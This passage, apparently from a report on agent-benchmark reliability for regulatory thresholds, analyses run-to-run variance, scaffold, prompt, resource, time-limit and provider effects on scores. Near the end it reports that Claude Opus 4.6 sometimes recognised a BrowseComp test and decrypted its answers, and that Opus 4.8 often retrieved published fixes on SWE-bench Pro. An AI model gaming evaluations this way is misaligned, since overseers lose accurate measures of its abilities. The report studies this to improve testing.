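The invented benchmark from earlier had 100 tasks, including 16 uncertain ones that the agent had a 50% chance of passing each time. The sum is 16 × 0.25 = 4, and dividing by 100² gives 0.0004. The square root is 0.02, or 2 points, which matches the spread of the five runs.

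Drawing the tasks at random as well makes the variance larger. Let P be the average of p over all tasks. An attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability P, so a score from N such tasks has this variance:

Variance with random tasks = P(1 − P) / N

The two formulas differ by the variance of p, divided by N, which comes from some tasks being harder than others. This term disappears when every run uses the same tasks, because the mix of easy and hard ones then stays the same. The two formulas give the same variance only if every task is equally hard for the agent.

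For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the second formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, twice the measured 1.1. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so chance accounts for about a quarter of the total variance and the choice of tasks for the rest. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, which had more tasks with mixed results, chance accounts for about half.

The average of p(1 − p) equals pass@1 minus pass^2, so readers can calculate the noise between identical runs from those two numbers and the number of tasks.

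Results for individual tasks give a much more accurate estimate of the noise between runs than a few total scores do. Wang simulated five runs of 100 tasks, with a 50% chance of success on each task, and estimated the noise both ways. The estimate from the total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual tasks.

The formula can understate the noise if task results are not independent. A slow server or an outage can affect many tasks in the same run, and in some benchmarks, tasks build on each other, so one early mistake spoils several results.

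### Shorter benchmarks are noisier

Both variances are inversely proportional to the number of tasks, so a benchmark with a quarter as many tasks has twice the standard deviation. The table's figures are calculated from DeepSWE-preview's results with R2E-Gym, assuming fewer tasks in the same mixture.

| Number of tasks | Standard deviation, same tasks every run | Standard deviation, new random tasks every run |
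|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 50 | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 30 | 6.1 points | 8.7 points |

The row for 50 tasks matters for the capability score proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues because their basket includes a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score on a single run of that subset could easily be five points above or below its average.

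Running 50 tasks ten times takes as many attempts as running 500 tasks once, and it reduces the noise from chance to the same 1.5 points. But as a measure of general ability, the repeated short test would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with 2.1 for the long one. Mustahsan and colleagues also conclude that, for any fixed budget, testers should use every available task before repeating any.

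*WatchPoint*'s results show that scores vary less over a whole benchmark than over small parts of it. If 11.5% of tasks change their result between two runs, the average of p(1 − p) is half of that, where p is a task's chance of success. The standard deviation of the score over all 980 tasks is then only about 0.8 points, because gains and losses mostly cancel out. Scores for single projects, with about 20 tasks each, changed much more. One fell from 60% to 25% in the GLM-5 comparison.

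### Do stronger and newer agents vary less?

The models in the KTH study are well behind today's best. Stronger agents might be more consistent, but tests show that only some newer agents are.

Mustahsan and colleagues tested several models 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning. They calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in single results that comes from differences between tasks rather than from chance. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% and had a correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 with the same tool scored 44.2% and had a correlation of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable.

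GPT-5's score, however, varied more between runs than GPT-4o's. The paper's figures imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for GPT-5 and 4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score was steadier because it failed most of the hard questions every time, whereas GPT-5 solved many of them in some runs but not others. On the 53 easiest questions, GPT-5's score varied less, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points against 3.8 for GPT-4o. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 was again more accurate but had a lower correlation and a more variable score.

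Variation between identical runs depends less on how strong an agent is than on how many tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. The variation has to shrink as an agent nears a perfect score. On 500 tasks, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 2.2 points for an agent that averages 50%, or 1.0 for one that averages 95%. Scores can therefore vary most near a cut-off in the middle of the scale.

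In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran a programming agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on 32 tasks. They chose a mid-range model so that its results would vary enough between runs to be noticeable. Across the five runs, the agent always passed the automatic checks on 15 tasks, always failed them on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. From these results, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points for the share of tasks passed, or about 8 if the tasks are also treated as a random sample.

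The headline score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points. It averages the pass rate with five ratings of the agent's work by another language model, so a 6-point change in the pass rate moves the headline score by 1 point. A composite score can therefore look steady even when half the tasks have unpredictable results.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports repeated runs of recent frontier models. An agent has eight hours to make a scientific program run faster, and its score on each of 32 tasks is the share of running time saved, or zero if the new program gives wrong results. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Three runs are too few to show that GPT-6 Astra is the steadier model.

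The researchers also rescored the finished programs without changing them. Rescoring alone moved the total by about 1.5 points, because running times vary and a few programs passed the correctness check only some of the time. By a very rough estimate, scoring noise may account for a third of the variance in GPT-6 Astra's score. So in tests that measure speed, part of the noise arises after the agent has finished.

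In *EvoWeb* (2026), agents carry out ten successive requests on each of 32 web applications. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. That fits the idea that stronger models' scores vary less between runs, but again each figure comes from only three runs.

On long tasks, identical runs can end in clear success or clear failure. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in real business software, where most tasks take more than 100 steps. On one task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points in three runs from the same starting state. In the best run, it failed only the part that used the ticketing software. *SaaS-Bench* attributes such gaps to early decisions, such as which application to open first, that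 can leave an agent with too few steps to recover. Across four models, taking the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score by about 8 points.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports a similar split in research work. Claude Opus 4.6 made routine engineering improvements of about the same size in each of four runs. On one problem, the large gain required a less obvious change to the goal the agent was training a model to meet, and the agent found that change in only two runs. The average of four such runs describes none of them well, and a single run could reveal the ability or miss it completely.

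### When rankings hold although scores move

Run-to-run noise often doesn't change the order of models, because the gaps between them are larger than the noise. In *EvoWeb*, the tiers of models are at least 0.05 apart, about twice the standard deviation of the noisiest models. But the gap of 0.001 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far too small to rank them.

*Business Arena* (2026) tested each model ten times in a simulated market where agents run companies. Differences between models explain 65% of the variation in final wealth, and differences between runs of the same model explain the other 35%. The benchmark's reliability, the share of variation in the reported results that reflects lasting differences between models, is 0.89 when results are averaged over five runs and 0.94 over ten. Applying the same formula to a single run gives about 0.63. All the runs used the same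 simulated market, so these figures don't cover how the models would compare in a different one.

An earlier version of *Accelerate Bench* gives the clearest comparison of scores and ranks. Liu and colleagues ran eight agents three times each. Each agent's total score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points across its runs, and its result on a single task varied by 7 to 13 points on average. Yet the same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only two or three of the 28 pairs changed places between any two rounds. The agents that swapped places had average scores within about three points of each other.

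A stable ranking is useful for a rule that compares models with one another, such as the EU's standard of matching the most advanced models, but less useful for a fixed cut-off. Hy4-Preview came first in all three rounds, but it scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, so it would have exceeded a 35% cut-off in only one.

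## How much do the prompt and the scaffold change the score?

For strong recent models, swapping one well-made scaffold for another often changes the score by no more than about five points. But some models work badly with particular scaffolds, and the difference can then approach 30 points. Rewording the prompt can also change the score, although the evidence for agents is limited.

### What a scaffold decides

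A scaffold gives the model instructions and runs its commands. It also sets the format of those commands, controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input, handles errors and ends the attempt. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of programming scaffolds, sorts such choices into 12 dimensions and warns that they depend on one another. Any of these choices can make an agent fail a task that the model could have solved.

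The scaffold's instructions can contradict the benchmark's. AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. One scaffold told them to return an answer anyway and set a separate marker to "false". *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some models then submitted their reasons for not answering, which lowered their accuracy.

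The command format can affect the score because the scaffold has to find a command in the model's text before it can run it. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, a model trained for programming. The model solved 52.6% of SWE-bench Verified with the OpenHands scaffold but only 8.4% with OpenCode, which could not read any commands in most attempts.

Scaffolds also differ in how they handle long attempts. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the history of an attempt outgrows the window, mini-SWE-agent stops, while OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code shorten the history and continue. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the model Qwen3.8-27B on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model overflowed its window on 11 tasks with mini-SWE-agent and on at most one with each of the other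 scaffolds. It also failed most of those 11 tasks with the other scaffolds, so the overflows lowered mini-SWE-agent's score only slightly.

A limit on the length of a single response lowered scores more. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On the benchmark's easier tasks, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed.

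Scaffolds also differ in when they accept an answer. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) classified the failures of three scaffolds, which each made 100 attempts. OpenHands-SDK submitted plausible but wrong solutions 14 times, while Goose and OpenCode never did. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, and OpenCode was more likely to run out of time.

### Why the training scaffold matters

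Developers often train a model for agent work on records of successful attempts. Those records contain one scaffold's prompts, tool names, command format and usual order of work, so the model learns these along with how to program. A different scaffold is then unlike what the model saw in training.

Thangarajah and colleagues tested four such models, and the two general models they came from, with four scaffolds. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

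| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (general) | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 | 25.2 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (general) | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| SERA-32B | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 | 54.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 | 52.6 |

The four specially trained models differ by 28 to 44 points between their best and worst scaffolds, and the two general models by 14 and 21. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the training causes the wider spread, but the table supports this less firmly than they suggest. Qwen3-32B, a general model, scores 72% lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenHands, a larger proportional drop than three of the four trained models show. Most of the OpenHands figures are also published results rather than the researchers'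 own runs. Still, the command format clearly caused SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B to fail with OpenCode, and no general model failed in a similar way.

Training Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 on records in several formats did not stop its score from depending on the scaffold. The model does as well with Claude Code as with OpenHands, but it loses about half its score with OpenCode and more than two-thirds with mini-SWE-agent.

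### One model at 63.5% and 34.9%

The largest difference backed by repeated runs comes from the KTH study. Over ten runs with each scaffold, Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a gap of 28.6 points. At temperature 0 the gap was 28.4 points. Chance can't explain a gap this large, because the standard error of the difference between two such averages is only about 0.6 points.

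DeepSWE-preview moved by 3 points in the opposite direction, from 31.4% with nano-agent to 34.4% with R2E-Gym. A gain is expected, because DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it with R2E-Gym. But Qwen3-32B, the general model it came from, gained 7.5 points from the same change without that training. The training added 15 points with nano-agent and 10.5 with R2E-Gym, so in this case most of what the model learned carried over to the unfamiliar scaffold.

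Bjarnason and colleagues did not isolate the cause of Devstral-2's gap. The scaffolds have different prompts and tools. They also ran with their default settings, which allowed 500 tool calls per attempt with nano-agent and 100 with R2E-Gym. The lower limit may have cut off some attempts.

Whatever the cause, a 50% cut-off would cover Devstral-2 with one scaffold, but with the other the model would fall 15 points short. The scaffold also changes how models compare. Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points with nano-agent but by only half a point with R2E-Gym, a difference that chance could easily explain.

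### Comparisons that find small differences

Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, with Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks, once per task. Qwen solved 48% with Goose and 50% with each of the others. MiniMax solved 38% with Goose and 46% with the others. The 95% interval for that 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the study can't rule out a substantial effect. (The paper's breakdown of failures counts slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points.)

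The difference in tokens was far larger. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The number of turns was similar, so the difference came mainly from how much text each turn involved. Part of the difference may also come from how the scaffolds report tokens.

Much work has gone into commercial scaffolds, so METR asked whether its own simple ones understate what models can do. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results. It also compares GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, with GPT-5 in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one.

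To test the differences, METR randomly resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, close to the 50% expected if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Codex probably did a little worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A non-significant result does not show that the scaffolds perform equally well. METR thought that small changes, such as telling agents not to give up early, might moderately improve the commercial scaffolds. Companies build these products for users who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a test by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so the best simple scaffold may depend on the model.

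Liu and Han's study, from October 2026, has the best design for separating scaffold effects from chance. They ran seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated some runs unchanged to measure how much the results vary by chance. Four of the models also attempted the benchmark's 447 easier tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with two figures where they ran the same model and scaffold twice.

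| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 |

In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, the 90% interval for the difference in score lies within five points of zero. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold reversed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run. Changing the model reversed the result on 26%.

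The exceptions were particular combinations of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds, apparently because of the cut-off responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, based on two runs of each, but the two scaffolds were less than two points apart on the easier tasks. A tester who had measured only one of these models would have reached the wrong conclusion about OpenCode in general.

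Here too, costs differed more than scores. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode but did not solve detectably more tasks. A rule that set one token budget for every scaffold would therefore leave some of them far fewer tokens for the task itself.

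### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks varied by 26.7 points across four scaffolds. In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.3% on one run and 86.7% when the run was repeated unchanged. With so few tasks, chance alone can produce a 13-point difference, half the largest difference between scaffolds. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time.

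Noise doesn't explain the KTH gap, however. The researchers' choices about what to hold constant matter more there. Liu and Han gave all three scaffolds the same step limit and made the two that shorten the history do so at the same point. Vats and Golev gave their scaffolds largely the same system prompt, including shared advice on how to tackle tasks. Both studies thus removed some of the usual differences between scaffolds, while the KTH researchers kept each scaffold's defaults.

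How well a scaffold is connected to a benchmark can affect the score more than the scaffold's design. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. METR looked for connection faults before comparing scores and found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Without that check, METR might have mistaken the scoring fault for a weak scaffold.

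The size of the gap also depends on which models are tested. The largest gaps involve openly available models that their developers trained specifically for programming, run in scaffolds that those developers may not have used. The small gaps come mostly from strong general models in widely used scaffolds, where people have had more opportunity to find and fix incompatibilities. This explanation is plausible, but no study has tested it by varying one factor at a time.

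Public leaderboard scores mix all these causes. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and scored from 33.6% to 63.4%. But different teams submitted these results at different times, with different amounts of effort. Even repeat submissions with the same scaffold and model name differed by a median of 5.4 points, and in one case by 23. We therefore can't tell from these gaps how much of the difference the scaffold caused.

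### Does the scaffold change the order of models?

Hobbhahn and colleagues' case for a minimal scaffold in the EU depends on scaffolds affecting all models about equally. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests many models and scaffolds on nine benchmarks, provides evidence against this. When Kapoor and colleagues tested models with Online Mind2Web, a benchmark for using websites, Anthropic's models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct.

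Agents also tended to score lower with a general-purpose scaffold than with one built for the benchmark. The benchmark-specific scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used the leaderboard's later data to separate the model's influence from the scaffold's. The data cover 29,923 attempts, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. The method splits the variation in results into several parts. Let M be the variance from lasting differences between models, and let I be the variance from models doing unusually well or badly with particular scaffolds. With s scaffolds and so many tasks that the effects of individual tasks average out, the reliability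 of a ranking of models is:

Reliability = M / (M + I/s)

A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models. If M and I are equal, a test with one scaffold has a reliability of 0.5, no matter how many tasks it includes, and a test with four scaffolds has a reliability of 0.8.

On the nine benchmarks, rankings of agents (fixed pairs of model and scaffold) had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves had a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84. With the same scaffolds, even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than 0.10. So a leaderboard can rank agents very reliably and still be a poor guide to which model is better.

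Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of models under two scaffolds would match. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58. Across all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues could not determine whether models or scaffolds accounted for more of the overall variation. On individual tasks, they estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds mattered more.

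Rankings are most likely to change among models of similar strength. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a new scaffold usually changes scores but roughly preserves the ranking, because a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one on a hard benchmark. Liu and Han cite a result from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam that fits this argument. Scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models with the same scaffold, though mostly in single runs.

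Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores, which a fixed cut-off would use, were substantially less reliable than rankings of models on every benchmark.

### What happens when the wording changes

Most experiments on wording use question-and-answer tasks, short tasks or small models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) is the closest to a regulator's concerns. It tested 15 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of every task in two benchmarks (165 tasks from GAIA and 26 about airline customer service). Some models were substantially more sensitive to the paraphrases than others, and the latest models were generally modestly less sensitive. Changing the tools' naming and data formats had little effect on most models. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, so it can't show whether a different scaffold would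 make a model more or less sensitive.

Rewording an instruction can lower an agent's score considerably when the new words no longer match the names used in the environment. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tested four small models in ScienceWorld, a simulated world for science tasks. Rewording the actions left the average score close to the original 50.9, but replacing the names of objects with synonyms cut it to 29.9. The agents could presumably follow the new sentence but did not recognise the object under its usual name. The researchers had trained these models on such tasks, so larger general models may cope better.

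Trained agents can also overlook a change in a tool's description. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) rewrote the description of a distance calculator to say that it returned only a fixed test value, and offered a new tool for the real calculation. The paper gives individual examples of models trained by two different methods still calling the old tool, but these don't show how often the error happens.

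*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) is the largest of these experiments, with about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions and ten models. But the questions cover mathematics and general knowledge, not long tasks with real software. Paraphrases and synonyms changed an agent's answer about 20 points more often than changes of layout, order or irrelevant detail did. For models outside the Qwen family, the difference was 11 points. These figures don't measure changes in score, because they also count cases where one wrong answer replaced another.

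In open-ended work, a prompt's wording can change how often a behaviour appears without changing the agent's overall behaviour. *Read and Ignore* (2026) let small models act freely in simulated public services, with ten runs for each wording and setting. In the education setting, the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction was 60% with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. But with every wording, it kept rereading files and hardly ever produced work of its own.

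In a small programming test, Thangarajah and colleagues changed the prompt to ask two of their trained models to write a plan of up to eight steps before starting on SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose by 1.8 to 2.4 points in all four pairs of model and scaffold. Each gain is small enough to be chance, but the fact that all four scores rose is weak evidence that planning helped.

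## How much do tools, machines and time limits change the score?

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, changing only the memory and processor limits moved a Claude model's score by 6 points. Time limits and tools can change scores more. Longer time limits closed a 20-point gap between two scaffolds. On another benchmark, two agents scored 14 and 21 points lower when they could no longer look up published solutions.

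### How the test computer becomes part of the test

During a test, an agent may install software, compile programs or train small models. If it uses more memory than the container allows, the system can kill the container and end the attempt. A time limit or a network fault can also cut an attempt short. Unless the tester notices, these interruptions count as failures by the model.

One Terminal-Bench task requires a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several quantities depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions, which needs far less memory. Both approaches are reasonable, but which one succeeds depends on the memory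 limit.

### Anthropic's experiment with memory and processor limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes a mismatch between the company's Terminal-Bench scores and the official leaderboard. Container errors were also causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the limits. A container has a guaranteed allocation, which the system reserves for it, and a hard limit, above which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure for each task, so even a brief rise in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's computing provider let containers exceed that figure briefly.

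Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement (1×) to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It reported error rates for three of the settings.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

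Between 1× and 3×, errors fell by almost two-thirds but the score hardly changed. The change in score had a p-value of 0.40, meaning chance alone would produce a change at least this large 40% of the time. Most of the attempts that crashed at 1× would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading towards a correct solution.

Above 3×, the extra resources began to help agents solve tasks. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from approaches that work only with ample resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

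Anthropic saw the same direction of effect with its other models, though the size varied. It also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. SWE-bench tasks need less computing power, so the effect should be smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, considers the test environment less important than the scaffold unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat.

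Anthropic advises benchmark makers to publish both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, and to set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 it suggests a hard limit of three times the recommended amount. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

Three points is a lenient standard for a benchmark this small. For an agent with the same mix of easy and hard tasks as DeepSWE-preview had with R2E-Gym, the score from a single run of 89 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points from chance alone. So gaps larger than three points also deserve doubt if they come from single runs.

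### Time limits reward speed

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and used the corrected version, 2.1, to study time limits. More than half of the failed attempts had run out of time, and the share ranged from 18% for Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% for Claude Code. About 12% of the attempts that ran out of time still passed, because the benchmark grades whatever the agent has left behind.

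At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. So Terminus-2 had lowered scores mainly by making the models slower. The smaller open models also solved more tasks as the limits rose, but they levelled off below the stronger models.

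Anthropic reported a similar effect for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the standard time limits, and 92.1% with the corrected tasks from version 2.1 and four-hour limits, roughly four times the usual length. GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3% under the same changes. Because Anthropic changed the time limits and the tasks together, these figures don't show how much each contributed. But a legal threshold of 90% would cover Mythos Preview only under the second set-up.

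A fixed time limit also makes the score depend on how fast a provider's servers produce text. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) estimated that choosing among providers could raise the average speed of the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% compared with its developer's own service. An increase of 90%, from 50 to 95 tokens a second, would let an agent write 85,500 tokens in 15 minutes instead of 45,000. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the servers, but it has not measured the effect.

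### What Terminal-Bench changed

Version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, a new and harder set of 74 tasks, still had some limits that were too tight. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by one of the benchmark's reviewers, reports that agents were failing some tasks because they had too little time or computing resources. Reviewers had checked each task separately before release, but they saw the problem clearly only when they looked at agents' attempts across the whole set.

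The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set limits for version 4.0. The team ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they should need, then chose limits low enough to be practical but high enough not to affect the results. Every task now has the same eight-hour time limit. Frontier models rarely or never reach it, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

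With this change, the benchmark largely stops measuring speed, which suits a rule about what a model can do at all. If the concern is how quickly a model could do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network before anyone notices, a tight time limit would be more informative.

### What tools and internet access add

In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives scores with and without tools on four benchmarks. These benchmarks consist mostly of questions rather than long tasks, but the results show how much tools can raise the same model's score.

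| Benchmark | Tools added | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | Web search and code | 56.8% → 64.7% | 40.0% → 53.1% |
| CharXiv Reasoning: charts | Python tools | 86.1% → 93.2% | 61.5% → 78.9% |
| LAB-Bench FigQA: figures in biology papers | Python tools | 79.7% → 89.0% | 58.5% → 75.1% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro: finding items in screenshots | Python tools | 79.5% → 92.8% | 57.7% → 83.1% |

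Tools added 7 to 13 points for Mythos Preview and 13 to 25 for the weaker Opus 4.6, which had more room to improve. They also reversed the order of two models on ScreenSpot-Pro, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.6 without tools but slightly lower with them. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act doesn't specify which tools to use, so differences like these would depend on the tester's choice.

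Internet access can help an agent do the work, but it can also let the agent look up the answer. SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, tests agents on bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the fixes may be online or in the project's stored history. Cursor, a maker of programming tools, found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

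Tasks that Opus 4.8 solved after retrieving the repair made up about 55 points of its score, but it lost only 14 points when Cursor blocked the access. This suggests that it could have solved most of those tasks without looking up the repair. Some of the drop may also come from blocking legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

Test makers can also keep internet access and try to prevent cheating. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if a check confirmed that the model had found it on such a site. Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents open internet access but tells them not to search for solutions. Its makers call this surprisingly effective but give no figures. An instruction is a weak safeguard for a legal test. In Anthropic's testing on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes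 recognised the test and then found and decrypted the answers, according to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Anthropic Engineering Blog*.

### The same model from different providers

Anyone can download an open model and sell access to it, so testers can often choose between providers. Epoch AI considers this choice the largest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models. It ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, averaged four runs for each, and found that every model's score varied by provider.

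Many of the causes were faults. Some providers rejected requests because of traffic limits, and others returned empty answers or cut them off early. The setting for how much the model should reason did not reach Amazon's service correctly through OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to providers, so three different settings gave the same performance. Providers also handled the newer model GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established ones, which is a problem for an authority that needs to test models soon after release.

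The interface can affect an agent's score as much as the provider does. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own interface and the standard one that many providers offer. Moonshot AI, which develops the open Kimi models, found that its model performed inconsistently across providers. It released a tool with reference scores, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, that lets users test whether a provider runs the model correctly.

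Some providers also compress models to save memory, for example by storing the model's internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that compression can leave a programming agent's final score unchanged while changing how the agent uses tools and how it fails. Matching scores are therefore weak evidence that two providers are running the same version of a model.

Safeguards can also change the score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, according to figures collected by R&D World (2026). Digital Applied (2026) reports that in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over the rest of the task after a safety refusal. Fable 5's score describes what customers can get from the service. Mythos 5's score is closer to what the model can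 do, which would make it more useful for a law that attaches duties to models, since someone might find a way around the safeguards.

### Software that changes after release

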